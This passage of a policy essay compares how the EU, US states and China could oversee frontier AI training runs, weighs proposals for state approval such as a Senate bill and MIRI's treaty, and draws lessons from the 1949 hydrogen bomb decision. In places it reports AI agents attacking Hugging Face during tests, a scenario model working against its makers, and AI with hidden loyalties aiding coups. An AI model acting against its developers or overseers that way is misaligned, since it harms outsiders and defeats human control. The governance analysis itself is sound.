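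The Chinese state is also involved in some companies directly. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Local government funds have invested in the AI developer Zhipu, and Chinese company law requires firms to support Communist Party organisations in the workplace. A state-appointed director or party official could learn about a training run and object to it, but this is an inference from their positions, and no public record shows one doing so.

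### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

A *Financial Times* report of August 2025 provides the best evidence that Chinese officials affected a particular training run. According to people familiar with the matter, the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after the company released its R1 model that January. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The failed attempt was reportedly the main reason the new model missed its planned launch in May.

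If the account is right, officials helped redirect a training run and unintentionally delayed a model. They wanted to promote Chinese chips, and nothing in the account suggests that they thought the model was unsafe. The evidence is thin because it comes from unnamed sources, and neither DeepSeek nor the government has published an instruction. "Encouraged" could mean anything from a polite suggestion to a threat. DeepSeek also had its own reasons to try Huawei, since American export controls made its supply of Nvidia chips unreliable. The same report attributed part of the delay to slow data labelling. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia suggests either that it could put technical needs ahead of the state's preference or that officials agreed to an exception.

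There is no public evidence that a Chinese Communist Party or state body has approved a training run in advance or cancelled one because of its dangers. But such decisions would be less likely to become public in China than in the United States, because Chinese companies rarely face the sworn testimony and free press that revealed OpenAI's internal decisions.

### The three systems compared

| Decision point | European Union | California, New York and Illinois | China |
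|---|---|---|---|
| Buying computing power | Company decides | Company decides | State can discourage or approve purchases of foreign chips |
| Starting training | Company decides and notifies the Commission | Company decides under its own framework | Company appears to decide, with some state pressure over chips |
| Continuing training | Company judges the risk | Company decides and reports certain incidents | No documented state decision |
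| Internal use | Company decides, and the Act may apply | Company decides and, in California, reports its risk assessments | Company decides, and registration is not required |
| Release | Company decides, but the Commission can restrict or recall the model | Company decides and publishes safety information | Regulator must register most public chatbots first |

European officials have the strongest legal right to know about a run, while Chinese officials have more control over the chips it needs. A Chinese company that already owned 100,000 suitable chips could apparently start the example run without telling a regulator. If it planned to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the European Commission.

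## Proposals for approval before training, and the hydrogen bomb precedent

Several proposals would bring governments closer to requiring permission before a company trains a model. In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would make developers of the largest models take part in federal testing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban large training runs and let American and Chinese inspectors veto smaller ones. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until people know how to control it. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario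 published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, a joint committee of executives and officials oversees the leading AI company.

| Proposal | Who decides | Threshold | Evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | The company, once it takes part in testing | More than 10^26 operations | Code, data, weights and federal test results | At least $1 million a day |
| MIRI treaty | US and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | All training code and data | Diplomatic pressure, sanctions and, if those fail, disruption of the project |
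| *AI 2027* committee | Executives and officials together | None | The company's own research | None described |

### What the Senate bill would leave to companies

Under the Senate bill, the Energy Department would test models for dangers such as loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, and attempts to deceive their designers, then send the developer a report. The developer must take part, but its model does not have to pass, so a company could lawfully release a model the day after receiving a report that it is dangerous. The ban on releasing untested models applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so employees could use it while the tests continued.

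Officials might still learn about a run before it began. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", which suggests that the department could ask for plans in advance. But the bill defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" above the threshold, so a company could argue that it has no duties towards a system it has not yet trained.

A developer that refused to cooperate for the 29 days in the earlier example would owe at least $29 million, about a sixth of the cost of the run, and the bill sets no maximum.

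The bill could lead to stronger controls. Within 360 days of it becoming law, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, covering licensing and continuous monitoring of AI hardware. It would also develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Congress would have to pass another law to require approval before training, and would also have to approve any change to the 10^26 threshold. The limit on changing the threshold stops officials from extending their own powers, but it could let a dangerous model trained with less computing power escape testing. A broader draft bill from the Office of Senator Blackburn contains sections with the same headings, so the proposal could also become law as part of a larger package.

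### How the treaty would work

Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the worked example's training run on 100,000 chips would need approval to last more than about four minutes. Even with approval, it would have to stop after seven hours, when it reached the treaty's absolute limit on training compute.

If a company planned a training run above 10^22 FLOP, its government would report the run beforehand to a technical body set up under the treaty and give the body's staff supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and both would have to approve the run in writing before it could start. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour. It could also authorise exceptions to the limits, for example for medical technology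 or self-driving cars.

The limits are low because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, as Scher and colleagues admit. They use computing power as a proxy for capability because inspectors can measure it. But better algorithms let developers build the same model with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would need only about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, barely enough to require approval. The treaty would therefore also ban some AI research, though they concede that banning research is normally a bad idea.

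To detect cheating, governments would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies but few individuals. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would sacrifice useful AI and America's technological lead, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. They propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full treaty.

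### Joint committees and companies' own proposals

In *AI 2027*, the US government gets seats on the Oversight Committee by expanding its contract with the leading developer, after a leak reveals that the company's newest model may be working against its makers. The committee has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether to keep using the model. AI eventually kills humanity in the ending where the committee carries on, while people keep control in the one where it slows down. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the scenario as a forecast and were not recommending such a committee. A weakness of the design is that the executives on the committee would lose money from a pause and the officials fear losing to China.

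Dario Amodei has proposed milder measures than state approval. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He also wants the law to require risk assessments. These would make companies examine a run in advance, but would give the state a veto only if an official could reject the assessments.

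According to *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks further scaling should depend on whether developers can show that more capable systems will remain safe and under human control. He said OpenAI was prepared to hold back scaling when necessary, but that technical fixes would not be enough on their own. OpenAI's plan for safety cases leaves the decision to its senior leaders, whereas a state approval body would take it away from them.

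### The argument for state approval

The main argument for state approval is that a dangerous training run can harm people outside the company, that any company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, and that only a state can make every company stop.

The claim about harm to outsiders is the easiest to defend. Hugging Face had no say in the tests during which OpenAI's agents attacked it. Opponents of approval could answer that courts can make developers pay for the damage they cause. That would work for a break-in, but not for a disaster that cost more than the developer was worth or killed the people who would have sued. Outsiders can also suffer if the state refuses a run, for instance if the model would have helped find a new medicine. People rarely blame an official for a cure that nobody discovered, so a regulator may be too cautious. The risk to outsiders is a good reason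 to give them a say, but it does not show that they should refuse most runs.

Competition makes restraint difficult but not impossible. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some training in 2026 while their rivals continued, though the delays lasted only weeks. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A single American company that paused would be caught sooner, because its domestic rivals are closer behind. Competition is therefore a stronger argument against long pauses than against short ones.

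A state can bind companies that would never join a voluntary agreement, but its authority mostly ends at its borders. Scher and colleagues think even an agreement between the United States and China would hold for only a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up, unless the two governments enforced it globally. National approval would thus solve the problem of competition between companies but not between countries.

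Competition between countries also affects how officials would use the power to approve training runs. Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force, for example, worries about not being first. An approval body that answered to officials with that worry might rarely refuse a run, and might press a company to start one it would rather postpone.

### Expertise, secrecy, capture and concentrated power

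Officials would have to judge runs that even the companies' researchers struggle to assess. The Senate bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up its testing programme. The department's laboratories have long experience of classified work, but they would compete with AI companies for the same specialists. A fixed limit on computing power requires much less expertise, because inspectors have to measure a run rather than predict its results. But the limit will stop some harmless runs and allow dangerous ones that fall below it.

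Secrecy would make mistakes harder to correct. The Senate bill provides for classified testing, so the public might never know whether officials had ignored a bad result. Companies, by contrast, worry that inspectors will see too much. MIRI's treaty would forbid inspectors to take data away, but a Chinese inspector could still remember how an American company's code worked. This risk should be limited because inspectors would review only runs far smaller than today's frontier runs.

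MIRI's treaty offers some protection against regulatory capture, because two rival states would have to approve each run, so a company could not get its way by influencing only one regulator. But either state could refuse harmless runs just to hold the other back.

The most serious objection is that whoever approves training could gain too much power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people trying to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and civil servants, who could refuse. AI capable of doing their work would remove that protection. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to a leader rather than to the law, systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful models by small groups. Those who might exploit these include heads of state and heads of AI companies.

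A president who controlled an approval body could create exclusive access by permitting one favoured project and blocking its competitors, or could make approval depend on political loyalty. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the members of the Oversight Committee end up with effective control of superintelligence, and so of the world. But an approval body could also reduce the danger by refusing any run whose developer would not let auditors look for hidden loyalties, the kind of check Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favour.

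Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people at a private company in control of superintelligence. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but a weaker one for giving officials wide discretion. A limit that applies to everyone, including the government, is safer in this respect than a licence that officials can grant to their friends. MIRI's treaty mostly relies on such a limit, and neither president could authorise a run above it alone.

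### How the United States decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb

The American government faced a comparable decision in the autumn of 1949, after President Harry Truman announced on 23 September that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. Lewis Strauss was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed America's nuclear weapons. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) wrote that his memo to his fellow commissioners had started the debate. He wanted the commission to consider a "super", or hydrogen bomb, which would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

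The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. It thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing, within five years, a weapon with some hundreds of times the explosive effect of existing atomic bombs. All eight members present opposed the all-out effort. The same report recommended more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use, so they were not against nuclear weapons in general.

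The advisers disagreed about whether to give up the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. Oppenheimer and five others wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced", because it might become a weapon of genocide. They thought building it would not deter the Soviet Union, and that America's atomic bombs could answer a Soviet attack. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi also condemned the weapon, but wanted to invite other countries to promise not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

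The Atomic Energy Commission normally decided for itself which weapons to develop. It referred this one to the president because the consequences went far beyond its technical work, according to *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), which it sent to Truman on 9 November. The commissioners expected Congress's atomic energy committee to take the matter up within weeks. They split three to two. The chairman, David Lilienthal, and commissioners Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted secret talks with Moscow first and, if those failed, development with the Defense Department's agreement. Smyth argued that Truman could reverse a refusal more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Dean replied that renouncing the weapon could give the Soviet Union a monopoly.

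Military and congressional leaders took Dean's side. In *The United States Military Position* (1949), the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that a hydrogen bomb in Soviet hands alone "would be intolerable". Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee, sent Truman the longest letter he had ever written to the president, arguing against those who opposed a crash effort. When the scientists met again in December, none wanted to change the October report.

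Truman gave the question to a special committee of the National Security Council made up of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. Lilienthal chaired the commission that had advised against the bomb, but he was only one of the committee's three members. Among other things, the committee recommended a wider review of American strategy. In a passage of its report quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, it asked whether finding out if the bomb would work "prejudges the more fundamental decisions" that would follow.

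On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had told the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including "the so-called hydrogen or superbomb" (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950, Truman Library). Truman's letter to Lilienthal that day (Truman 1950) described the task more narrowly, as finding out whether the weapon was technically feasible. He left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department. He also ordered work on the means of delivering the bomb to begin at the same time, as Acting Defense Secretary William Foster recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, so the government was preparing to use the weapon before it knew whether it would work.

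Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* reported that, as of August 1950, it was still impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb three years later. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York later judged that the advisers had been basically correct. The three-year gap suggests that the United States could have waited somewhat longer. The Soviet test also shows that Truman's officials were right to believe they faced competition.

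### What carries over to AI

Some of the world's best physicists clearly and unanimously advised Truman's government against the crash programme, and it overruled them largely because a rival might go ahead. Better technical staff at an AI approval body would not prevent the same outcome. One case cannot show that security committees always approve, but an American official who feared that China would develop superintelligence first could use the Joint Chiefs' reasoning almost unchanged.

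The special committee's worry about prejudging later decisions also applies to AI. The scientific advisers warned that nobody could explore the hydrogen bomb without developing and testing it, and AI developers likewise have to train a model to find out what it can do. Training may be the harder case, because a bomb test destroys the device, while a training run leaves a model that people can use, copy or steal. An official who approved a run only to see what happens would already have let the company create a model that might be dangerous.

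Truman had more control over the hydrogen bomb than a president would have over AI. The government owned the nuclear materials and ran the weapons programme, so if he had refused, no American company could have built the bomb instead. AI companies have their own chips and researchers, so a president would need a law, and people to enforce it, to stop them. The hydrogen bomb also had no known peaceful use, whereas customers and investors would lose something whenever an approval body refused an AI model, and they would press the body to approve it.

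AI training also moves faster than hydrogen bomb development did. Truman decided 93 days after the advisers' report, and the commission expected development to take at least three years. Three training runs like the worked example could finish in those 93 days. Truman also decided only once, for a whole class of weapon, while an AI approval body would have to decide each time a company proposed another run. The body could keep up only by setting rules in advance or by reviewing plans while companies were still buying chips.

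Fermi and Rabi could propose a pledge without inspectors because they expected to detect a Soviet test from a distance. A training run produces no explosion or radioactive dust, and a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one serving customers when seen from outside. An AI treaty would therefore need inspectors inside the data centres, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to allow them.
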